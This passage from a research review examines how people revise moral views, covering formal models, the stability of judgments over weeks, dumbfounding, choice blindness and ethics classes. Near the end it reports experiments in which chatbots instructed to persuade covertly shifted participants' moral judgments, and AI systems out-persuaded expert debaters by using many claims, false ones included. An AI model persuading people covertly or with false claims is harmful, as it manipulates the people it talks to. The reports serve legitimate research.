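With the first set of weights, she adopts the single principle and changes the two judgments that conflict with it. With the second set, she keeps the three principles and all ten judgments. Two people who start with the same judgments can therefore reach different equilibria because one cares more about simplicity. We can use the model to state exactly what they would disagree about, but not to determine which of them is right.

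Beisbart and colleagues set out to clarify a philosophical method, not to predict how people change their minds. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) also study versions of the model numerically in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. To test the model on people, researchers would have to estimate each person's three weights from one set of revisions and use them to predict another. Many people may have no theory and feel no need for one that covers their judgments. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the internal alignment in their model to reflective equilibrium, but internal alignment requires less of people, since a person could adjust her principles to fit her feelings without noticing.

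### Changing through other people

In his *social intuitionist model* of 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people rarely revise their moral views by reasoning alone. On his account, a moral judgment begins as an intuition, a quick sense that something is right or wrong. People usually reason afterwards, to justify the judgment, and may keep it even after they run out of reasons.

Reasons matter more in conversation than in private thought. Explaining a judgment to someone may trigger a new intuition in them, perhaps by getting them to picture the case from the victim's side. The views of friends and neighbours also influence people, even when nobody offers an argument. Haidt allowed that a person can sometimes reason her way to a judgment against her intuition, or privately imagine another point of view and come to feel differently. He thought both were uncommon outside groups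 such as philosophers.

The experiments on counterexamples and outcomes don't refute Haidt's claim, even though participants changed their views without anyone arguing with them. Reading about a dilemma or its consequences could trigger a new intuition in private, as Haidt allows. His claim is about how often this happens in ordinary life, and an experiment that gives people dilemmas can't measure how often they would have thought of them on their own.

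Haidt's model resembles external alignment because in both, people move towards the views of those around them. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' learner adopts a friend's weights on general principles, so when the friend persuades her about one case, she should also change her mind about other cases under the same principle. If she acquires only the friend's intuition about that case, as she might in Haidt's model, her other judgments could stay the same. Researchers could test which happens by having people discuss a single kidney case with a friend, then asking them privately about cases that share its features.

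Many of these models are compatible, since a person could learn rules from her parents, adjust them after a bad outcome and give one up after hearing an argument against it. The models differ on what a person stores and which events should change it.

| Model | What a person stores | What triggers revision | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences with Bayesian beliefs | A ranking of outcomes, and beliefs about facts | New information | Nobody changes their view of a policy without learning something relevant to its effects |
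| Salient considerations | A fixed weighing of reasons, and a changing set of salient ones | An experience or setting that changes what is salient | Preferences can reverse, and reverse back, with no new facts |
| Bayesian rule learning | Probabilities for rival rules | New examples of what people forbid | Examples inside a narrow rule strengthen it gradually, and a clear one outside it can overturn it |
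| Value alignment | Weights on principles, and feelings about individuals | Learning the values of people one cares about, or feelings that conflict with one's principles | Attachment to one outsider raises concern for others like them |
| Learning from consequences | A value for each action or way of deciding | An outcome better or worse than expected | People rely more on a strategy that has turned out well, even in new kinds of dilemma |
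| Coherence | A network of principles, judgments, feelings and factual beliefs | A conflict within the network | One case can weaken a general principle, and a moral judgment can change a factual belief |
| Reflective equilibrium | Commitments, a theory, and the commitments one began with | A poor fit between theory and commitments | Revision stops at a stable point that depends on the starting commitments and on the value placed on simplicity |
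| Social intuitionism | Intuitions | Other people's reactions and arguments | People change mostly through contact with others, and seldom by reasoning alone |

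## How stable people's moral answers are over time

Most models of moral revision imply that a person's view changes only in response to something, such as new information, a bad outcome or an argument. If nothing relevant happens between two judgments of the same case, the person's answers should match, apart from noise. Researchers have tested this by asking people the same moral questions days or weeks apart. Quite a few answers change, either because people's views are changing or because their answers are noisy. Designers usually survey each participant only once, so they can't see these changes.

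### The same dilemmas, three weeks running

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people about six *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which somebody can cause one person's death to save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They judged the same dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two waves so that fewer people would remember the stories. They analysed answers from 288 people for the first two waves and 241 for all three, nearly all of them from the UK.

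| | First to second wave | Second to third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between ratings | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ratings that changed at all | 49% | 43% |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14% | 12% |

A reversal is a change in rating that crosses the midpoint, so that a participant who thought the character should act now thinks he should not, or vice versa. Between the first two waves, the reversal rate ranged from 8 per cent for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient for his organs to 20 per cent for one about gas. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so few were slips around the middle of the scale.

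The reversals were spread across participants rather than concentrated in a few erratic people. If every participant had a 14 per cent chance of reversing on each dilemma, we would expect about 40 per cent never to reverse, 40 per cent to reverse once and 16 per cent to reverse twice. The actual figures were 46, 33 and 16 per cent.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong examined whether people had changed their minds for reasons. In the third wave, 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people accounted for 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two waves, so they reversed hardly more often than everyone else. Three tests of how reflective or open-minded people are were poor predictors of who would change. However, people can be wrong about why they changed an answer, and one of the tests was not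 very reliable.

A change made for a reason should also last. The odds of reversing by the third wave were about five times as high for people who had already reversed between the first two as for others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes generally did not persist, but the odds alone don't establish this. Together with the overall reversal rates, they imply that roughly a third of those who reversed once did so again, compared with about 9 per cent of the others.

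If the reversals were pure noise, nearly half of those people would have reversed again. Suppose someone says "should" with the same probability each time, and her first two answers differ. She is equally likely to have given them in either order, so her third answer will differ from her second half the time, whatever the probability. The expected figure here is slightly below half because some answers fall on the midpoint. If all the reversals were lasting changes of mind, hardly anyone would have reversed again. A third did, which is closer to the figure expected from noise, so most of the reversals were probably not reasoned changes, but a sizeable minority may have lasted.

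Dilemmas might produce unusually unstable answers because they set moral concerns against one another. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that earlier researchers found similar correlations for other moral questionnaires. Many of those correlations are for scores that average several answers, however, and averages tend to be steadier than single answers. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) had already compared dilemmas more directly with the individual items of two moral questionnaires, and found that all of them were similarly stable on three measures.

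### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues had people choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session, so a participant could judge the same two patients 20 times. The researchers randomized which side each patient appeared on and varied the order of the patients' features, which made the repeats harder to spot.

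*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to one repeated question that match her most frequent answer. Someone who picks the same patient 17 times out of 20 has a stability of 85 per cent. The table covers the 52 participants Boerstler and colleagues analysed in that study.

| | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
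| Three controversial pairs | 52.9–71.9% | 85.8–87.9% |

In the most evenly divided pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. The average stability was 86.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points.

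It would be natural to read this as meaning that about 14 per cent of people would answer differently if a designer asked them again, but the real figure is higher. A person with stability s gives two different answers with probability 2s(1 − s), because her less usual answer can come first or second. This assumes that each answer is independent of the last. Averaged over all participants, the probability is

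2 × (0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144²) ≈ 0.19

The standard deviation enters because the average of s² is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. If everyone had a stability of 86.4 per cent, the result would be 23.5 per cent. It is lower because some people never change their answer. A hospital that surveyed these participants on two days would therefore get conflicting answers to this question from about one in five. The 14 per cent reversal rate for the sacrificial dilemmas also comes from comparing two answers, so we should compare it with this 19 per cent.

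Stability scores are also fairly high even when answers are random. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would score 59 per cent on average over 20 answers and 66 per cent over six, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. This makes it risky to compare scores between studies that repeated their questions a different number of times.

The best predictor of instability was how close the two patients' fitted scores were. For the controversial pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54. Haste does not seem to explain the instability, since on the evenly divided pair participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of features to compare doesn't explain it either, since the patients in one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and stability was still 99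 per cent.

The researchers recruited 82 people and excluded the 30 who gave fewer than 300 answers, leaving 52 participants. People who keep coming back are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the public's answers may well be less stable than these figures suggest. But doctors or kidney patients might have more settled views than online workers with no stake in the matter.

### Four groups of participants

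Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with more people, and looked for changes in both what participants chose and how they decided. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and each included 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features.

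Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. In one, a patient would gain five more years of life than the other but was worse off on the seven remaining features. In the most balanced comparisons, each patient had the advantage on four features. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. At 20 per cent, two answers from the same person to that comparison would differ roughly 20 to 32 per cent of the time, depending on how much stability varied between people. One sentence in the paper defines response stability as the share of answers that deviate from the usual one, but the formula counts the answers that match it.

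To measure changes in how people decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate weighted sum of the features to each session's answers. They then had the models from two sessions judge 10,000 random pairs of patients, and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the result is 0.6. Each person's total is the sum over consecutive sessions. (People who attended fewer sessions would have lower totals for that reason alone, unless the researchers adjusted for it.)

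The researchers divided participants at the median on both measures, which makes about half of them "unstable" by definition.

| | Model more stable | Model less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

The two measures go together, with a correlation of 0.65, so most people were either stable on both or unstable on both.

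Keswani and colleagues propose three ways people's decisions changed or failed to change. They use *entropy* to measure how widely a person spreads her attention across eight features. It is 0 if only one feature affects her choices and about 2.1 if all eight matter equally.

- *Simplification*: people with stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature. Their entropy fell over the sessions, with a correlation of −0.23 for those with stable models and −0.19 for those without.
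- *Little change despite unstable answers*: people with unstable answers but stable models used many features throughout.
- *Shifting weights*: people who were unstable on both measures used the most features, and the importance of each feature in their fitted models changed a great deal between sessions. They also answered faster than the people whose answers alone were unstable.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network for each person, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its scores into probabilities. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. An ordinary neural network gave similar results. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyone's answers together. Its gap was only 5 points, but it made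 more errors than the individual models in all four stability groups.

### What noise alone would produce

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not "just random noise" because it increases with the difficulty of the comparison, the number of features a person uses and the time she takes. But random-utility models already predict more instability in difficult comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, someone whose weights never change would answer as follows:

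| Gap between the two patients' scores | Chance of giving her usual answer | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

The same person can therefore be 99 per cent stable on an easy pair and 86 per cent stable on a hard one. People in the Moral Machine data also took longer over close calls, so we expect slower answers to be less stable, although the Bradley-Terry model does not predict response times.

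Measuring difficulty by the gap between fitted scores can exaggerate its link with stability, because consistent answers also widen that gap. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and they still found that people were less stable in close cases. This makes their correlation better evidence about difficulty, though a random-utility model would still predict it.

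Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that some people may have been indifferent between the patients. Indifference would be compatible with a fixed ranking too, but it cannot be the usual explanation. An indifferent person would pick each patient about half the time, while an average stability of 86 per cent implies that most participants clearly favoured one.

Noise can also make a person's fitted models disagree. In the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs. The researchers also invented a decision-maker who always followed the same rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using other features only to break ties. Models fitted to this decision-maker's answers agreed on 88 per cent of pairs. The researchers took the difference as evidence that real people change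 how they decide.

However, a person with fixed weights and noisy answers would also fall short of 88 per cent. Each session would contain different random errors, so the program would fit somewhat different weights each time. A fairer comparison would simulate people with fixed weights who answer as noisily as the participants did. Disagreement between sessions would be evidence of change only if it exceeded the disagreement in the simulation.

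People's answers to the controversial questions are noisy, but they still depend a good deal on who is answering. On the evenly divided pair, two answers from different participants would differ about half the time, compared with 19 per cent for two answers from the same participant. The difference looks small when averaged over every possible pair, where models of different people agreed 73 to 75 per cent of the time, because the average includes many pairs on which almost everyone would agree.

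Keswani and colleagues' evidence for shifting weights has a similar weakness. Their measure adds up the squared changes in each feature's importance from one session to the next, so it can only grow. In the least stable group, its correlation with the session number was 0.74, but it would also rise if people's weights were fixed and the fitted weights varied by chance. The researchers had also put people in this group partly because their models disagreed. Real shifts in weights would contradict a model with fixed weights, but we can't tell from these results how much of the apparent shifting was real.

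Higher error rates are ambiguous for the same reason. Even a perfect model will get 5 per cent of answers wrong for someone whose answers are 95 per cent stable, and 20 per cent wrong for someone whose answers are 80 per cent stable. A gap of 16 points between groups could therefore arise without anyone changing their mind.

### Changes that fixed weights cannot explain

If people have fixed weights and a constant amount of noise, the models fitted to two of their sessions should agree equally well however far apart the sessions are. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement was slightly lower when the gap was longer (ρ = −0.12). This is some evidence that people's ways of deciding drift, but elapsed time accounts for only a little over 1 per cent of the variation in agreement. The researchers also pooled pairs of sessions from all participants, so the correlation could arise because people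 who left longer gaps were less careful throughout. Comparing short and long gaps within each person would rule this out.

They also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors over time, though only by a few percentage points. For the second session, the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Errors would not increase if participants' weights and noise stayed constant, but they could increase if participants became more careless while their views stayed the same. Researchers could distinguish drifting views from carelessness by also training models on the last session and testing them on earlier ones. If people's views drift, errors should increase with the time between sessions in both directions. If people get careless, later sessions should be harder to predict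 whichever session the model was trained on.

The shift towards using fewer features is the clearest departure from fixed weights, because a constant amount of noise would not be expected to cause it. Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants may have tired and fallen back on the feature they cared about most, or may have worked out their views by answering. A designer might want to use the earlier answers if people got tired and the later ones if their views became clearer.

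Tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a session took about 22 minutes and participants usually had nearly two days to recover before the next one. Boredom is more plausible, since by the fourth session they had judged 180 pairs of patients.

Participants' accounts of their own decisions give some support to the idea of a shortcut. After the fifth session, people rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers, who used the fewest features, still rated more of them as influential than their choices implied. This mismatch was larger than for other participants, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant and did not appear when people ranked the features. If these participants had concluded that only one or two features mattered, we would expect them to say so. But they may have used other features in ways that a weighted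 sum cannot detect, such as to break ties.

People can also appear to be simplifying when their relative weights are constant. A model fitted to noisy answers will give some weight by accident to features that a person ignores. If she becomes more consistent with practice, those accidental weights shrink and her fitted model looks simpler. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the correlation between ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.74, which hints that practice makes people more consistent, though the increase may partly reflect who came back for the third wave. A random-utility model could accommodate such a change by letting the noise shrink over time.

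If participants simplified because they were bored, they should return to using more features when they take the survey again six months later. If they simplified because they had worked out what they thought, they should keep using the simpler method.

The kidney surveys could also help distinguish noise, mood and drift, because they repeated questions both within and between sessions. If the noise in each answer is independent, two answers to the same question should differ as often within a session as they do a week apart. If a person's mood or focus changes from day to day, answers from the same session should match more often than answers from different days. If their views are drifting, mismatches should become more common as the number of days between answers increases. Participants might remember some of their answers within a session, so comparing short and long gaps between sessions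 would be more informative than comparing same-day and different-day answers.

### Moral foundations over several years

Two weeks may be too short to see much genuine change. Political scientists have data over longer periods from questionnaires based on Moral Foundations Theory, which score people on five basic moral concerns, or foundations. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite correlations between two rounds of the questionnaire of 0.68 to 0.82 in one earlier study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another, depending on the foundation.

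In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues tested whether people's scores were stable enough to count as lasting traits. They had measured the same people around 2008 and again around 2010. Kevin Smith, the lead author, said in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology* that they "just didn’t find much evidence of heritability or stability".

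Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop the theory, replied on the website for his book The Righteous Mind. He objected that the researchers had improvised a very short and poor measure for the first round, then switched to a better questionnaire for the second. Haidt has an obvious interest in defending the theory, but his objection is a good one, because changing the questions between rounds can change people's scores even when their views stay the same. He concludes that the data show nothing about stability.

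Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) found in *Ideology Justifies Morality* that political attitudes were more stable over time than scores on the moral foundations. Their samples included more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies panel, more than 400 Australians and several hundred American online workers, according to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape persons morals*. The difference in stability could mean that people's political views are more settled than their general moral concerns, or that the moral questionnaire is noisier.

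People may also hold firmer views on particular issues than their questionnaire scores suggest. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) notes that attitudes tend to withstand a direct challenge when people see them as having a moral basis. Someone may oppose the death penalty for decades while her answers about how much she values authority change from year to year.

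With at least three rounds of the same questionnaire, researchers can start to separate noise from change. Suppose scores from neighbouring rounds have a correlation of 0.70. If only noise keeps it below 1, the correlation between the first and third rounds should also be 0.70, because noise affects every pair of rounds equally. But suppose people's underlying views also change, and the correlation between neighbouring rounds would be 0.80 without noise. Noise then multiplies it by 0.875, giving 0.70. Over two intervals, the correlation without noise falls to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and noise lowers it to 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.56. This calculation assumes that noise is equally strong in every round and that views change at a steady rate. Researchers would need more rounds to check those assumptions.

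## What makes people change their moral views

Much of the change in people's answers from one week to the next is noise, but some people give up a moral view and never return to it. In different models of moral revision, the cause is argument, other people's influence or experience. Researchers have tested argument most often, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Some asked for moral judgments, while others recorded political attitudes, food purchases or donations, which can change even when a person's view of what is right stays the same.

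### People who run out of reasons

*Moral dumbfounding* means holding on to a moral judgment, stubbornly and with some puzzlement, without supporting reasons. Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described it in 2000 after interviewing 31 American students. In their best-known story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students who called this wrong mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many eventually said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The share who thought the act was all right rose only from 20 to 32 per cent by the end of the interview.

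Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that such students do have reasons, but the interviewer has ruled those reasons out. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that nobody would be harmed.

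They then ran a similar interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. Nineteen heard the counterargument that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their mind. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Although this looks like dumbfounding, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the mismatch to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm were possible, or had assumed they had to.

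In the third study, Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking reasons only if they believed the act was harmless and thought that harmless acts are never wrong. Fourteen of 53 students met both conditions, and four of those had disapproved of the act. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict and another gave up the principle. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

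The study cannot establish that dumbfounding is as rare as one in 53, because 39 of the students had a reason available and so could not have been dumbfounded. Of the three who sincerely disapproved without a reason, one was dumbfounded, but three people are too few to estimate a rate. Comparing the groups is more informative. Only 4 of the 14 students without a reason had condemned the act, compared with about 32 of the 39 who had one.

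The students' judgments therefore matched their reasons, but the study doesn't show which came first. Someone who feels that an act is wrong may conclude that it must do harm, as coherence models predict. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but argue that people who sincerely expect harm still have a reason for their judgment. The interviews also provide little evidence on whether arguments change minds, because students who didn't believe the counterargument had no reason to change theirs.

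### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test whether people notice when their recorded moral views have been reversed. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate how much they agreed with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. The statements were on a slip of paper over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and revealed a version that reversed the meaning of two statements they would later discuss. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to.

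The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants corrected 47 per cent of the reversals, either at once or when the researchers later asked whether anything had seemed odd. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their own position at least once.

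Indifference doesn't explain why people missed the reversals of their answers. The average missed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points, and people missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme answers. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others, though politically active people did seem better at noticing them on the topical issues.

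Participants may have trusted the page more than their memory and then defended what was written there as best they could. Even so, the result shows that people can easily give reasons that played no part in their original answer. This fits Haidt's view that moral reasoning mostly justifies judgments people have already made. But Hall and colleagues point out that the result also poses a problem for his view, because if people had a gut feeling about each issue, the reversed statement ought to have felt wrong.

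Because of choice blindness, people may also approve a summary of their values, such as a set of fitted weights or a values card, that includes something they never believed. Designers who ask participants whether such a summary is accurate could check for this by reversing one item and counting how many people object.

Reasons that people invent in this way may later change their minds. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that used a similar trick, the first with 140 people. A week later, participants' attitudes had moved towards the answers they had never given, and had moved further if the researchers had asked them to argue for those answers. The experiments measured political attitudes rather than moral judgments.

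### Reading reasons for the other side

*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) reports a more direct test of whether reasons change moral decisions. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, most people kept their first decision, and that decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side more favourably.

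The group that read only supporting reasons is an important comparison because some people would have switched anyway. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same dilemmas again within about a week, 14 per cent of judgments reversed, though no one had offered an argument.

In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) found similar resistance to changing positions on social and political issues among 3,001 people. Many who kept their position became more confident in it after reading reasons for both sides.

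People who keep a decision after reading the other side's reasons may not be stubborn. Someone who has just decided not to kill one person to save five already knows that her choice saves fewer lives. She may also have chosen her side because she found its reasons better, in which case we would expect her to rate them higher. In the 2019 study, however, people favoured their own side's reasons even after the researchers accounted for how new the reasons were to them. A fairer test of whether arguments change moral views would use reasons that participants had not considered and would find believable.

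People's own reasons may have more effect before they decide. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that people who thought about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas gave more weight to moral norms. This suggests that reasons can influence choices, not just justify them afterward. But PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* notes that the researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so it is unclear what kind of reasoning produced the effect.

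### Classes on eating meat

University classes give people more time to consider an argument. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

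In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Students may have given the questionnaire answers they thought their teachers wanted, but that would hardly explain the change in their purchases.

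The same three philosophers ran a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, with 730 students in three classes. Everyone read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no detectable difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. Among the students whose receipts the researchers had, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases. It did not fall in a comparison group that had not taken the classes.

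These results are evidence against the idea that arguments almost never change moral judgments, but they don't show that the students' basic values changed. A student who had always thought it wrong to cause animals needless pain might have learned how much pain factory farms cause. The standard treatment, in which people revise their factual beliefs but keep their preferences, could explain that change in judgment. It could also explain why these classes worked better than reasons about invented dilemmas, which give people no facts to learn.

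Teaching could also change how people make moral decisions. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) attribute the change in students' views to their trusting their intuitions less. If they are right, a class on one topic might also change students' views on topics it didn't cover. The meat classes would be a convenient place to test this.

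Discussion groups also expose students to social pressure, and *deliberative polls* do the same to their participants. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend deliberating on five national issues. A control group answered the same questions without deliberating. The deliberators' policy attitudes changed a good deal more than the control group's, and supporters of the two parties moved closer together.

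The control group rules out explanations such as events in the news that weekend, but it can't separate the effect of the briefing material from the effect of meeting friendly people from the other party. Policy attitudes also depend on both moral views and predictions. A voter who comes to support higher immigration may have changed her mind about what her country owes to foreigners, or only about what immigration does to wages.

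### Advice from chatbots

Chatbots let researchers vary the argument and the adviser separately. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment from May 2023 in which participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would kill five people. Some first read advice from ChatGPT, with or without a supporting argument. Others read the same advice from an unnamed moral adviser. The advice influenced people's judgments even without an argument, so at least some of its effect must have come from something other than reasons.

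This experiment measured how people form a judgment, since they saw the advice before answering. The participants who resisted reasons in the 2018 experiment had already committed to a view. This difference may matter a great deal for surveys, because advice that would barely move someone with a settled view could largely determine the answer of someone who is still forming one.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which fifty-three people rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a chatbot that was not. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. The shifts were between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, which is large, and after two weeks they had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Judgments of the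 scenarios discussed with the second chatbot did not change. Participants did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points out that a temporary shift is hard to tell from public compliance, in which people change their answers to satisfy someone but privately keep their view. A shift that lasts two weeks in people who did not notice the persuasion is harder to explain as compliance. But it is odd for the effect of a short conversation to grow, and a study of 53 people needs repeating before anyone relies on it. People also did not change their views on how much to punish the acts, though we might expect them to if they had thoroughly revised their views of how wrong the acts were.

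### Debaters, fundraisers and AI systems

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI did not measure moral judgments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

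In the first two studies, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, and this time they moved people 9.7 points. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

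The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

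These findings suggest that people's minds can be changed by more than appeals to feeling, at least about policy. They are less encouraging about people's ability to weigh evidence, since false claims worked about as well as true ones. But this doesn't show that people reasoned badly, because someone who can't check a claim will respond to it the same way whether or not it is true. A hospital that let participants discuss kidney allocation with a chatbot before a survey would still have to worry about what the chatbot told them.

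In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. A larger donation is not evidence of a new moral view, since many people already think they should give more than they do.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. The table covers the 2,782 people from the policy studies who answered, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

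| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Some conversations may have more lasting effects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes.

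### Updating or returning to a settled view

Outside experiments, researchers don't know what arguments a person has heard, but they can still check whether changes in her views last. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) did this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* by comparing two models. In *active updating*, a person changes her view in response to what she encounters and keeps the new view until something else changes it. In *settled dispositions*, she forms a lasting view early in life, and her survey answers vary around it.

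The models make different predictions about a third interview. Suppose one person answers 2 and then 6 on a seven-point scale, and another answers 6 and then 2. If people update, the first person should answer about 6 next time and the second about 2, because only the latest answer matters. If their dispositions are settled, both should answer about 4, because each earlier answer is an equally good clue to the same underlying view. Researchers can therefore estimate

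predicted third answer = constant + b × second answer + c × first answer

and see whether c is close to zero, as in pure updating, or close to b, as in settled dispositions.

Noise complicates this. Suppose that answers from neighbouring interviews have a correlation of 0.70, as in the example of the moral questionnaires. For scores on a standard scale, the weights would be:

| | Correlation of first and third answers | Weight on second answer (b) | Weight on first answer (c) |
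|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed views, noisy answers | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Changing views, noisy answers | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Changing views, no noise | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0 |

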